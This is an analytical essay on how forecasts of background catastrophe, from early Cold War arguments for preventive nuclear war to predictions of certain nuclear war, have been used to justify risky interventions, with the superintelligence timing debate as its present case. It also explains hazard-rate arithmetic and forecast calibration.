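# How forecasts of background catastrophe get used to justify risky technology

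## How a forecast of disaster becomes a case for taking a risk

People who want to build or do something dangerous sometimes argue that doing nothing is dangerous too, because a nuclear war, a famine or some other disaster is coming anyway. Their argument depends on the size of the background risk, which is the chance of a catastrophe from causes other than the technology or action in question. In the early Cold War, some Americans argued this way for preventive war, a war started now to avoid a worse one later. In the 1960s and 1970s, advocates of coercive population control used forecasts of famine in the same way. The present dispute is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A superintelligence might kill everyone, but it might also protect humanity from other threats to its survival, so some people conclude that building it early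 is safer.

The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A disaster is likely if nothing changes.
2. A risky intervention would prevent it.
3. So the intervention's own risk is worth accepting.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected the reasons people had given her for not slowing AI down. One was that delay would prolong the world's exposure to other catastrophes. She quoted a 2015 version by Nick Beckstead, who argued that if advanced AI comes sooner, and the world survives the dangers of the AI itself, the world "will spend less time at risk from these other factors". Grace added that she had not heard the argument lately.

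The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He objects to people who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He compares it instead to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it a small daily risk of death keeps accumulating. On this view no option is safe, and the choice is between "different risky trajectories".

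That much is hard to dispute, but the conclusion can be wrong even if the first premise is true, as the heart patient shows. Even if the diagnosis is correct and the disease will eventually be fatal, surgery this month could be a mistake. The disease may progress slowly, or the operation may leave most of it in place. The operation may be more dangerous than the disease. A better surgeon may arrive next year, or a drug may work nearly as well.

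### What the argument has to establish

Anyone who argues from a coming disaster to a risky remedy therefore owes five estimates:

- the size of the background risk during the delay in question
- the share of that risk the intervention would remove
- the risk the intervention adds
- what waiting would gain
- what safer alternatives could do

Time matters here because background risk and the risk of a launch usually change differently over time. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, while a transition risk comes from passing once through a change, such as switching on a very powerful AI. (Bostrom, who set out the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls the second a step risk.) Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk because, as the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out, one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030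 than by 2029. A state risk therefore always gives some reason to hurry, but whether a transition risk favors hurrying or waiting depends on whether preparation makes the change safer.

The distinction between state risk and step risk can support either speed or delay, depending on which hazards are counted. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to the 2014 book, Bostrom then judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI, which was a big reason he thought fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. His 2026 paper is much more favorable to speed. It counts only the interests of people alive now, and their state risk is mostly ordinary death from age and disease, which is much more frequent than catastrophe.

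It is easier to assume that a technology would remove a given share of the risk than to show it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, arrives at 100% more or less by definition, since a superintelligent AI that shares human goals would pose no threat itself and would be powerful enough to eliminate every other threat. Bostrom makes a more modest claim about war and bioweapons, writing that such a system could help countries coordinate and could counter new weapons. The estimate should also account for whether governments would take the system's advice.

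Waiting would most obviously allow more safety research. Grace adds that relations between countries change, and so does public opinion, sometimes very fast, as in February 2020. A year's delay also gives people eight billion person-years, of which they need to use only a tiny part well.

Safer alternatives strengthen the case for waiting in two ways. They may deliver some of the benefit directly, as Grace thinks narrow medical AI might do for longevity, though she notes that others disagree. They also reduce the harm done by waiting. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Launching superintelligence in 50 years might then make sense, because the wait would do less harm than a ten-year wait would today. Five years at the full rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it is equivalent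 to 9.5 years at the full rate.

### From a yearly risk to a century of risk

Forecasters state background risk sometimes per year and sometimes per century, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between the two. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. To find the risk over a longer period, multiply the yearly chances of escape. At a hazard of 2% the chance of getting through one year is 0.98, through two years 0.98 × 0.98, and through *n* years 0.98 to the power *n*. The chance of a catastrophe by then is whatever remains:

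risk over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, where *h* is the yearly hazard

If the risk of catastrophe is 2% every year, the chance of having escaped it falls to half after about 35 years. The average wait for the catastrophe is longer, at 50 years, because a few very long escapes pull the average up. This average is 1 divided by the annual risk. Bostrom uses the same rule to turn the death rate of healthy young adults, about 0.07% a year, into a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

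| Yearly hazard | Risk over 5 years | Risk over 50 years | Risk over 100 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 4.9% | 39% | 63% | 100 years |
| 2% | 9.6% | 64% | 87% | 50 years |

Two mistakes are common. One is to add the yearly risks, so that a 2% risk each year becomes a certainty over fifty years, when the true figure is 64%. The other is to conclude from "once in 50 years on average" that the disaster is due in year 50. If the yearly risk is constant, a world that has survived 49 years faces the same 2% risk in the next year as it did in the first.

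Real hazards vary over time, rising in a crisis and falling after a treaty. An estimate of the risk over a whole century is therefore a poor guide to the danger of a short delay, because it doesn't show when the risk is highest. A five-year delay is dangerous if most of the risk falls within those five years, but adds almost no danger if most of it is sixty years away.

### A century of danger against one launch

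A hypothetical example shows how badly using the wrong time period can distort a decision. A government is considering a technology that would permanently end a background risk. Its advisers estimate the background risk at 10% over the next century and the risk of launching the technology at 5%. They recommend launching it because 5% is the lower risk.

But the 10% is the risk over a century of never launching. Suppose nobody has proposed that, and the critics inside the government want five more years of safety work first. If the danger is the same every year, 10% over a century is about 0.105% a year, or roughly 0.5% over five years. The advisers should have compared that 0.5% risk from waiting with how much five years of safety work would reduce the 5% risk from launching.

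| Choice | Background risk before launch | Risk at launch | Total risk over the century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | none | 5% | 5.0% |
| Wait five years, learn nothing | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Wait five years, launch risk falls to 4.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Wait five years, launch risk halves | 0.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Never launch | 10% over the century | none | 10.0% |

So the advisers were right that launching now is better than never launching, but this is almost no help in deciding whether to launch now, because the government could also wait. Waiting five years is better if the work done in that time can cut the launch risk by more than about half a percentage point.

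The other estimates can also change the answer. If the technology would remove only half of the background hazard, launching immediately leaves a total risk of about 9.9% over the century, against 10% for never launching, so there is almost no case for the technology. If a treaty could halve the hazard during the five-year wait, the wait would carry a risk of about a quarter of a per cent.

Delay is not always the better choice. If the background hazard is 2% a year instead, waiting five years carries a 9.6% risk of catastrophe, more than the entire risk of the launch. The government should then go ahead at once, even if five more years would make the technology perfectly safe. The choice depends on the size of the yearly hazard, which is why people argue about it.

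McAleese rightly compares the risks per year of delay. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects), and that each year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. If those were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove ten thousand times more risk than it added. But McAleese also considers man-made risks, which are much harder to estimate. He estimates that a year's delay would increase the total risk if it added more than about one percentage point of risk from other dangers. He calls his figures very uncertain.

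Bostrom also begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching, then drops it as too simple because the real decision may be when to launch. Formal models of that decision give a rule for how long it is best to wait, but somebody still has to supply the hazard rate.

### How to check a forecast

Forecasters earn trust in their hazard rates, if at all, through calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on seven of every ten days given a 70% chance of rain. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives a made-up record of 64 predictions. The predictions are perfectly calibrated at 75%, where nine of twelve events happened, but not at 0%, where two of eight happened.

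The usual way to score such a record is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. The meteorologist Glenn Brier, who introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), also counted the gap for the event not happening, so his scale runs to 2. He wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their views, and wrote that under his rule a forecaster who claims certainty without the skill to back it is "fooling nobody but himself". On this scale, his sample of ten rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

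Weather forecasters can do this because they get a new result every day, but a forecast of nuclear war within ten years gets only one. Suppose three people put the chance of war at 1%, 10% and 99%, and ten years pass without one. They had given that outcome chances of 99%, 90% and 1%. Theulti­mate result therefore favours the 1% forecast over the 10% forecast by only 99 to 90, but favours the 10% forecast over the 99% forecast by 90 to 1. The Brier penalty is 0.01 for the 10% forecast and 0.98 for the 99% forecast. A decade without nuclear war disproves a claim that war was certain within that time, but it is only weak evidence against a 10% warning.

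Even a long record does little to distinguish good forecasters of rare disasters from bad ones. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 2% and another puts it at 0.1%, their Brier scores for a year without one are 0.0004 and 0.000001, both close to the perfect score of zero. Fifty such years have a 36% chance of occurring if the first forecaster is right and a 95% chance if the second is, so they favour the lower estimate by less than three to one. Yet over the next hundred years the first forecaster sees an 87% chance of catastrophe and the second sees a chance of under 10%, and the two would give a government opposite advice about a risky remedy.

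The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, told the interviewer Andy Fitch that pinning down a one per cent chance by experiment might take a thousand trials. Human extinction can't be tested this way, so estimates of its probability have to rest on indirect evidence and reasoning, which scientists are less comfortable with.

Warnings of disaster are also hard to score because they usually come with a condition, "if nothing changes", and then things change, sometimes because of the warning. If the disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can say, sometimes correctly, that the condition was not met. To judge that claim, a historian has to find out what the forecaster said would happen under the policies that governments later adopted, and whether the forecaster wrote that prediction down beforehand.

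## 1939–1955: Atomic weapons and the case for striking first

### The fear of a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might soon be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany seemed interested. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the early work on the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb. The weapon would be terrible whoever owned it, but building it first looked safer if Hitler was going to have it anyway.

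The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the start. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that German officials held a secret meeting on nuclear fission in April 1939 and immediately set up a project in the war office. But the project stayed small. According to the Deutsches Museum, German Army Ordnance judged late in 1941 that the research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency. By the end of 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into an industrial program. They had also mismeasured graphite and wrongly rejected it as a material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. That left them dependent on heavy water, and Allied saboteurs repeatedly attacked their only supply.

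The Americans knew little of this and were expanding their own program. By Ord's figures, they spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in its first three. It would have been hard to reassure them. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German side, later said he had tried to tell Allied scientists that the Germans were not building a bomb. If he did, the Allies would probably have taken it for disinformation, according to a review of Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*.

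In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific side of an Allied intelligence mission in Europe, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one "in a reasonable time". The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around then, the only scientist to leave for moral reasons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. The forecast of a German bomb had justified the project, but work continued after Goudsmit's conclusion. The museum quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who describes a gradual shift in the project's purpose from deterring Germany to striking first, with Japan as the target.

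### Compton's odds of burning the atmosphere

The bomb also briefly seemed to pose a greater danger than any German weapon. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

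The only figure for how much risk Compton would have accepted comes from an interview he gave to the novelist Pearl Buck for *The American Weekly* in 1959, and later writers disagree about it. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reports that Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he would go ahead only if the chance was below three in one million, which is nine times as high. The passage usually quoted from Buck's article gives three in a million and says the calculated chance was slightly less, so Horgan's version looks like a slip. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million comes to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting anyone not yet born.

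It isn't clear that anyone used such a threshold at the time. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of igniting the air. Bethe had checked the idea in 1942 and found it extremely unlikely, and his colleague Emil Konopinski later did more careful calculations. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had seen neither man's calculations.

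Bethe was right that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but Ord is uneasy about how the physicists reached that answer, because wartime secrecy ruled out outside review and they wanted the bomb to work. He points to Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. American scientists predicted a yield of 5 megatons and got three times that, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert. They made this mistake even though they knew more by then and had spent longer on the calculation than the wartime physicists had spent on theirs.

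The comparison with Nazi rule also no longer applied by the first atomic test, Trinity, in July 1945. Germany had surrendered in May, so escaping Nazi rule was no longer a reason to take whatever risk remained.

### When would the Soviet Union have the bomb?

After Hiroshima, forecasters tried to predict when the Soviet Union would build its own atomic bomb. American policy on diplomacy, demobilization and military deployment depended on how long the US nuclear monopoly would last. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin found estimates ranging from two years to never. The Soviets tested their first bomb on August 29, 1949.

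| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time to a Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen. Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | 2 years too late |
| Sen. Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | perhaps 2 years | almost 2 years too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | about 2 years too late |
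| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | at least 4 years | at least 2½ years too late |
| CIA | September 1948 | probably by mid-1953 | about 4 years too late |

Groves knew more secrets than anyone else on the list but made the worst forecasts. In September 1945 he said the Soviets would need seven to ten years to build a bomb, and in October he said five to twenty. He knew that his side had cornered 97% of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Gordin thinks Groves correctly identified what would slow the Soviets down. But Groves missed how much Stalin could force out of a ruined economy by leaving civilian needs unmet and stripping factories from occupied Europe. He also seems to have ignored Soviet spying, though he knew more about it than most.

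Even the more moderate forecasters agreed less than they seemed to. Most did not specify whether "five years" meant five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. Some gave the same five-year estimate in 1949 that they had given in 1945.

The surprise influenced the next big decision, whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses an atomic explosion to set off fusion. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program. Most of them argued that if the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate well enough with atomic bombs. But the Soviets had just beaten almost every estimate, so it was hard for officials to count on them being slow to build the new weapon. By the usual account of the decisive meeting, on January 31, 1950, President Harry Truman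 asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and approved the work within minutes.

The advisers who told Truman that the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb were right. The United States exploded a fusion device in 1952 and the Soviets followed in 1953, having started their research before Truman decided to pursue the bomb. Oppenheimer's committee had allowed for a Soviet hydrogen bomb and still advised against an American one, so the Soviet test doesn't show that its advice was wrong.

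### Russell's ultimatum

Some people drew a more drastic conclusion from the coming end of the monopoly. The best known is the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. He was a better forecaster than Groves. In November 1945 he told the House of Lords that the Soviets would have the bomb "within a few years", that atomic bombs would get cheaper and more destructive, and that a fusion bomb would come later. He thought a nuclear war would destroy civilization, and that only a world government with a monopoly of force could prevent one in the long run.

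In an article of October 1945, Bertrand Russell proposed a confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would have to join. If it refused after being given time to consider, he argued, war would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". In December 1947 he suggested telling the Soviets to join an alliance on the alliance's terms or face war. He was inclined to think they would give in.

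Whether this amounts to advocating preventive war is still in dispute. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates three positions:

- **Unconditional preventive war:** the West should attack, now or soon.
- **A threat expected to work:** the West should attack unless the Soviets accept international controls, and they probably will accept.
- **A threat expected to fail:** the West should make the same demand and carry out the same threat, though the Soviets will probably refuse.

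Perkins finds that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly made threats that he expected to work. He never called for an unconditional attack. In a letter of September 1945 he wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

Russell became less confident that threatening war would make the Soviet Union yield in 1948, after a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet resistance to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In March he still favored the threat but offered no opinion on whether it would succeed. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, that war would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" but would still be worthwhile. "Communism must be wiped out," he added, and he did not think the Russians would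 yield without war. Perkins counts this as the one clear case of a threat that Russell expected to fail.

Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, had been much harsher. He argued that a great power is so unlikely to give up its sovereignty under an ultimatum that making war conditional on its refusal hardly matters. After Perkins defended Russell, Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, imagined a serial killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress. The killer, he argued, is no less wicked for thinking that he probably won't meet one. Lackey also pointed out that Stalin would have given way only if he believed the threat, and would probably have believed it only if Truman had publicly committed to carrying it out. On this argument, Russell was recommending either a bluff that probably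 wouldn't work or a promise of mass killing.

In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz defends Russell more fully than Perkins does. He argues that Russell's aim was peace, and compares him to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession rather than a prosecutor who asks the court to impose it. In a later reply, Perkins objects that this makes the policy sound too gentle, because the Soviets would have faced an actual war if they had refused. Russell said so himself in 1959: "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." Perkins therefore treats the Marseille letter as morally equivalent to advocating war.

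Perkins seems right that Russell's beliefs affect how much we should blame him, but Lackey has the stronger argument about the policy itself. The danger of an ultimatum depended on how likely the Soviets actually were to refuse, and Russell had very little evidence about that.

### A small war now or a large one later

Lackey reconstructs the reasoning behind the ultimatum as a utilitarian calculation. On this reasoning, once the Soviets have the bomb, a two-sided nuclear war is likely at some point. A one-sided war now would be much smaller, so if those are the only choices, the West should fight now.

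On its own terms, this argument looks strong even if a later war is unlikely. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a war now would kill 10 million people, a later one would kill 200 million, and fighting now would rule out the later war entirely. If the later war is 5% likely, the expected deaths are equal, because 5% of 200 million is 10 million. At any higher probability, striking first results in fewer expected deaths. Spread evenly over fifty years, 5% is a risk of only about 0.1% a year.

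The expected death toll from a threat looks even lower. If there were only a one-in-five chance that the Soviets would refuse, and giving in would also rule out the later war, the threat would lead to 2 million expected deaths. That would be fewer than the expected deaths from the later war if that war were more than 1% likely.

Better calibration would not have defeated this argument. In the early 1950s Russell put the chances of war at six to four. A careful critic might have said only 10%, but that is still twice the break-even figure, and nobody in 1948 could have shown that the true risk was under 5%. The fact that the war never came doesn't show it either. Better forecasts of the Soviet bomb would have strengthened the argument, because people who correctly expected a bomb within a few years had more reason to hurry than those who believed Groves and thought they had fifteen years.

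One weakness in Russell's argument was his assumption that American bombs would win a war quickly. When a listener asked in 1948 how he knew this, he said that people who knew had told him. Lackey reports that the American stockpile held only two bombs in 1945, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. A military study in 1949 found that even a hundred accurate hits would not stop the Red Army from moving west. The Air Force also could not count on delivering its bombs. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of the strategic bomber force failed to get off the ground, and in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey expects that a preventive war would have killed huge numbers of Russians and ended with the Soviets occupying Western Europe, an occupation that the ultimatum alone might have provoked. The size of the stockpile was a closely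 kept secret, but he thinks Russell should have allowed for his own ignorance.

It was also optimistic to assume that one war would end the danger. A defeated Soviet Union could have rebuilt, or another country could have made its own bomb. To allow for this, divide the deaths in a war now by the later deaths multiplied by the share of the later risk that the war would remove. The break-even probability changes a great deal:

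| Deaths in a war now | Share of later risk removed | Later war must be at least this likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | all | 5% |
| 10 million | half | 10% |
| 50 million | all | 25% |
| 50 million | half | 50% |
| 50 million | a fifth | striking first never pays |

Advocates of striking first should have compared it with the best peaceful policy available, rather than with a future in which the West did nothing useful. If a later war was 20% likely with no change in policy, but alliances, deterrence and arms control could reduce that to 4%, striking first would be a mistake even on the original numbers.

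Such policies were already under discussion. In 1947 the diplomat George Kennan argued for patient containment. He thought the Kremlin was in no hurry because its doctrine predicted eventual victory, and he warned that open threats could push it into a position from which it could not easily back down. Blitz thinks Russell weakened his case by not answering Kennan. Einstein wanted to invite the Soviets into a world government, start without them if they refused, and keep working toward their joining. Blitz suspects this would have achieved little, but it didn't require an ultimatum. Deterrence became more stable in the late 1960s, when each side had weapons that could survive an attack and strike back, and so had less to gain by going first. Arms control could also reduce the danger without a war, although the failure of the Baruch Plan showed how hard it would be to reach an agreement.

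As Perkins points out, Russell's 1945 article proposing the confederation also described a less ambitious plan, an American-led defensive alliance much like the later NATO. In April 1948 Russell ranked a stable division of the world first among the outcomes he thought worth ranking. He thought it unlikely, but it is roughly what happened.

### "Why not today?"

People attribute a blunt argument for striking first to John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory. He is supposed to have said that if you proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, "I say why not today?", and that if you proposed five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock.

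Blitz traces the remark, which writers often date to 1950, through later books to Clay Blair's article "Passing of a Great Mind" in *Life*. The magazine published it on February 25, 1957, seventeen days after von Neumann died, so he had no chance to confirm or correct the reported words. Blitz also observes that the remark, unlike Russell's position, leaves the Soviets no way to avoid the attack.

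The reasoning holds if war is certain and grows more destructive every day, because any delay then makes the war worse. If war is only likely, the reasoning depends on the same uncertain estimates as Russell's argument.

Scholars disagree about whether game theory supported von Neumann's case for striking first. The economist Alexander Field argues in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (2014) that it did, at least in its usual form. If both sides are purely self-interested and each does better by striking whatever the other does, both should strike. Field takes the long peace as evidence that people don't behave as the theory assumes. The political scientist Frank Zagare argues instead in *Explaining the Long Peace* (2018) that rational rivals can keep the peace if they value the existing situation enough and can credibly threaten to hit back. In his view, von Neumann's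 mistake lay in his assumptions about the conflict.

Zagare's point is more useful here because the best strategy depends on which game a government is playing, and a government can't learn that from the mathematics. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by striking no matter what the other does. If both sides prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, each does best to hold back as long as it expects the other to. Russell later compared the Cold War to Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each driver's best move depends on what the other will do, and both die if neither swerves.

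### Washington says no

The argument reached a wide public in 1950, after the Soviets had acquired the bomb and the Korean War had begun. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the country should consider starting "a war of aggression for peace". The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson after he said that, if ordered, he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week".

TIME's *Background For War* (1950) gave as the case for war that America's effective lead would never be greater, because a few hundred bombs would be enough for the Soviets to wreck American industry, however many more the United States had. The case against was that American bombers could destroy Soviet factories but not the weapons already made and hidden, which the magazine put at between ten and sixty. The Red Army would meanwhile take Western Europe, which was worth more to Moscow than everything the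 United States could destroy in Russia. Because war in 1950 would no longer be one-sided, there was a much weaker argument for fighting then to avoid a worse war later.

The government had already rejected striking first in NSC-68, the secret strategy paper of April 1950 that called for a large military buildup. NSC-68 predicted that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", and that many Americans, and more people abroad, would doubt that the war was just or that the government had really tried for peace. It also predicted that victory in such a war would make it harder to build a decent international order and leave the United States little closer to winning the underlying conflict of ideas.

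The break-even calculation treats 10 million people whom a government certainly kills as equivalent to 10 million expected deaths in a war that may never happen. Many moral views reject that equivalence, and so does the traditional law of self-defense. In 1842 Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that a country may strike first only when the danger is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Even a well-calibrated forecast of war within a generation falls far short of that standard.

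Truman said publicly in September 1950 that the United States did not believe in preventive war. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration considered the question again once both the United States and the Soviet Union had fusion weapons. It rejected preventive war, and any action meant to provoke war, in its basic security policy of January 1955, NSC 5501.

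## 1960–1990: Predictions of certain nuclear war, and what survival shows

After Eisenhower decided against preventive war, the United States still faced the danger that Russell had once wanted to end by threatening such a war. Over the next three decades, many of the people who warned loudest about that danger wanted fewer weapons. But, much like the advocates of striking first, they argued that the present course led to disaster and that the risks of leaving it were therefore worth taking. A few also set a deadline, which makes their forecasts unusually easy to check.

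### Snow's certainty

In December 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, gave an address to American scientists called "The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science". The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists printed excerpts. Snow told his audience that they knew, more directly than any politician did, that a dozen or more states could equip themselves with nuclear bombs in perhaps six years. They also knew, he said, that if enough states made enough bombs, some would blow up, through "accident, or folly, or madness". He claimed "the certainty of statistical truth" for this second prediction.

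Snow then said that governments could either limit nuclear arms, beginning with a ban on tests, or let the arms race continue and accelerate. He admitted that limits carried risks, most obviously Soviet cheating. But if the arms race continued, he said, it was a "certainty" that a bomb would go off "within, at the most, ten years" (quoted in Mueller 2010, *Atomic Obsession*). He argued that a sane man does not hesitate between a risk and a certainty.

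Other disarmers also used the argument from state risk to oppose nuclear weapons. A statement in the same FAS newsletter urged the United States to start dismantling its overseas missile bases, even at some risk, because the risks of existing policy were "grave and cumulative".

Snow was right that if every bomb has some chance each year of going off by accident or misuse, and that chance never shrinks toward zero, an explosion is almost certain eventually. But how soon to expect one depends on the size of that chance. The world had very roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons during the 1960s. If each had one chance in 100,000 of exploding in a given year, the chance of at least one explosion would be 26% a year and 95% over ten years, which is about what Snow predicted. If each had one chance in 10 million, the risk over ten years would be only 3%. Snow had no data that could show which rate was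 closer to the truth.

Reading his "certainty" as 95% is generous to him. No bomb had gone off except in tests by the end of 1970, so his Brier score is 0.90, where lower is better. A forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01. His claim about the spread of weapons is harder to score. In *Accidental War*, Goldstein and Miller report a version in which 12 countries would be able to make fissionable material by 1965. Perhaps that many could have, but in the ten years after his speech only China joined the declared nuclear powers, and Israel probably built its first weapons in secret.

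### Forecasts with looser deadlines

Few of the other famous warnings were as easy to check as Snow's.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Deadline | What it supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand Russell | 1951 | Extinction, barbarism or world government | End of the century | World government |
| C. P. Snow | 1960 | Bombs going off if the arms race accelerates | 1970 | A test ban |
| Herman Kahn | 1960 | A cataclysm without more serious strategic thought | 2000, perhaps 1965 | Civil defense and war planning |
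| Hans Morgenthau | 1979 | A nuclear world war that nobody can prevent | None | Nothing |
| Jonathan Schell | 1982 | Extinction or the abolition of nuclear weapons | "Soon" | Abolition |

In 1951, Russell predicted that by 2000, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", the world would end, fall into barbarism after losing most of its people, or unite under one government. *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Mueller, 2018) quotes the three possibilities in full. None of them had happened by 2000. Russell had allowed for an exception, but he didn't say what would count as unforeseeable.

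A decade later he was just as worried. Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, wrote that the human race "may soon be dying". He reprinted his 1945 House of Lords speech, which said that "either war stops or else the whole of civilized mankind stops", and found nothing in it to withdraw. The speech also contained a good forecast, that there would probably be no great war within the next ten years. In 1948 Russell had used the danger of nuclear war to argue for an ultimatum to Moscow, but in 1961 he used it to argue for disarmament and a world authority that the Soviets could accept. His estimate of the danger had hardly changed, so it can't explain why he changed his remedy.

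Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, strongly doubted that an uncontrolled arms race could go on for decades without disaster, and he wanted governments to plan for fighting and surviving a nuclear war. Russell complained that Kahn urged the United States to spend $30 billion on civil defense for reasons that "do not bear examination". Kahn's forecast is hard to fault only because he made it depend on "more serious and sober thought", and nobody can say how much would have been enough.

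In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a strategic nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could be done about it. Someone who believed that would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, by contrast, became a focal point for the American antinuclear movement. Schell thought that humanity would soon either "sink into the final coma" or rid itself of nuclear weapons, but it has done neither in the forty-four years since.

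Some warnings were so vague that the people who made them could later redefine them. In the late 1950s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter wrote of a "world of persistent danger" in which preventing general war over the next decade would be "hard at best". At the end of the Cold War he said that the likelihood of such a war was "never very large". Mueller remarks that Wohlstetter had apparently neglected to say so at the time. A reader in 1959 could have taken him to mean a 2% or a 50% chance of war, and those probabilities would have justified very different policies.

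Public fear did not closely follow the number of weapons. Mueller counts over 400 articles a year on nuclear subjects in an index of American magazines for 1961 to 1963, about 120 in 1967, and 665 in 1983, though the arsenals had grown enormously while coverage was low. He concludes that fear followed political tension. That was reasonable if, as he also argues, political quarrels rather than weapons cause wars, because tension was then a better sign of danger than the size of the arsenals.

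### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so 2026 is the seventy-seventh year in which two hostile countries could have fought a nuclear war. None has. How surprising this is depends on the yearly hazard:

| Constant yearly hazard | Chance of no nuclear war, 1949–2026 | Risk over any ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 1% |
| 1% | 46% | 10% |
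| 2% | 21% | 18% |
| 5% | 2% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 65% |
| 26% (Snow's rate) | about 1 in 10 billion | 95% |

If the risk of nuclear war had been 10% a year, the world would have had only about a one in 3,000 chance of avoiding it for this long. A risk of 5% a year is also hard to defend. Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would have produced so long a period without nuclear war less than one time in twenty, and that standard rules out constant risks above about 3.8% a year.

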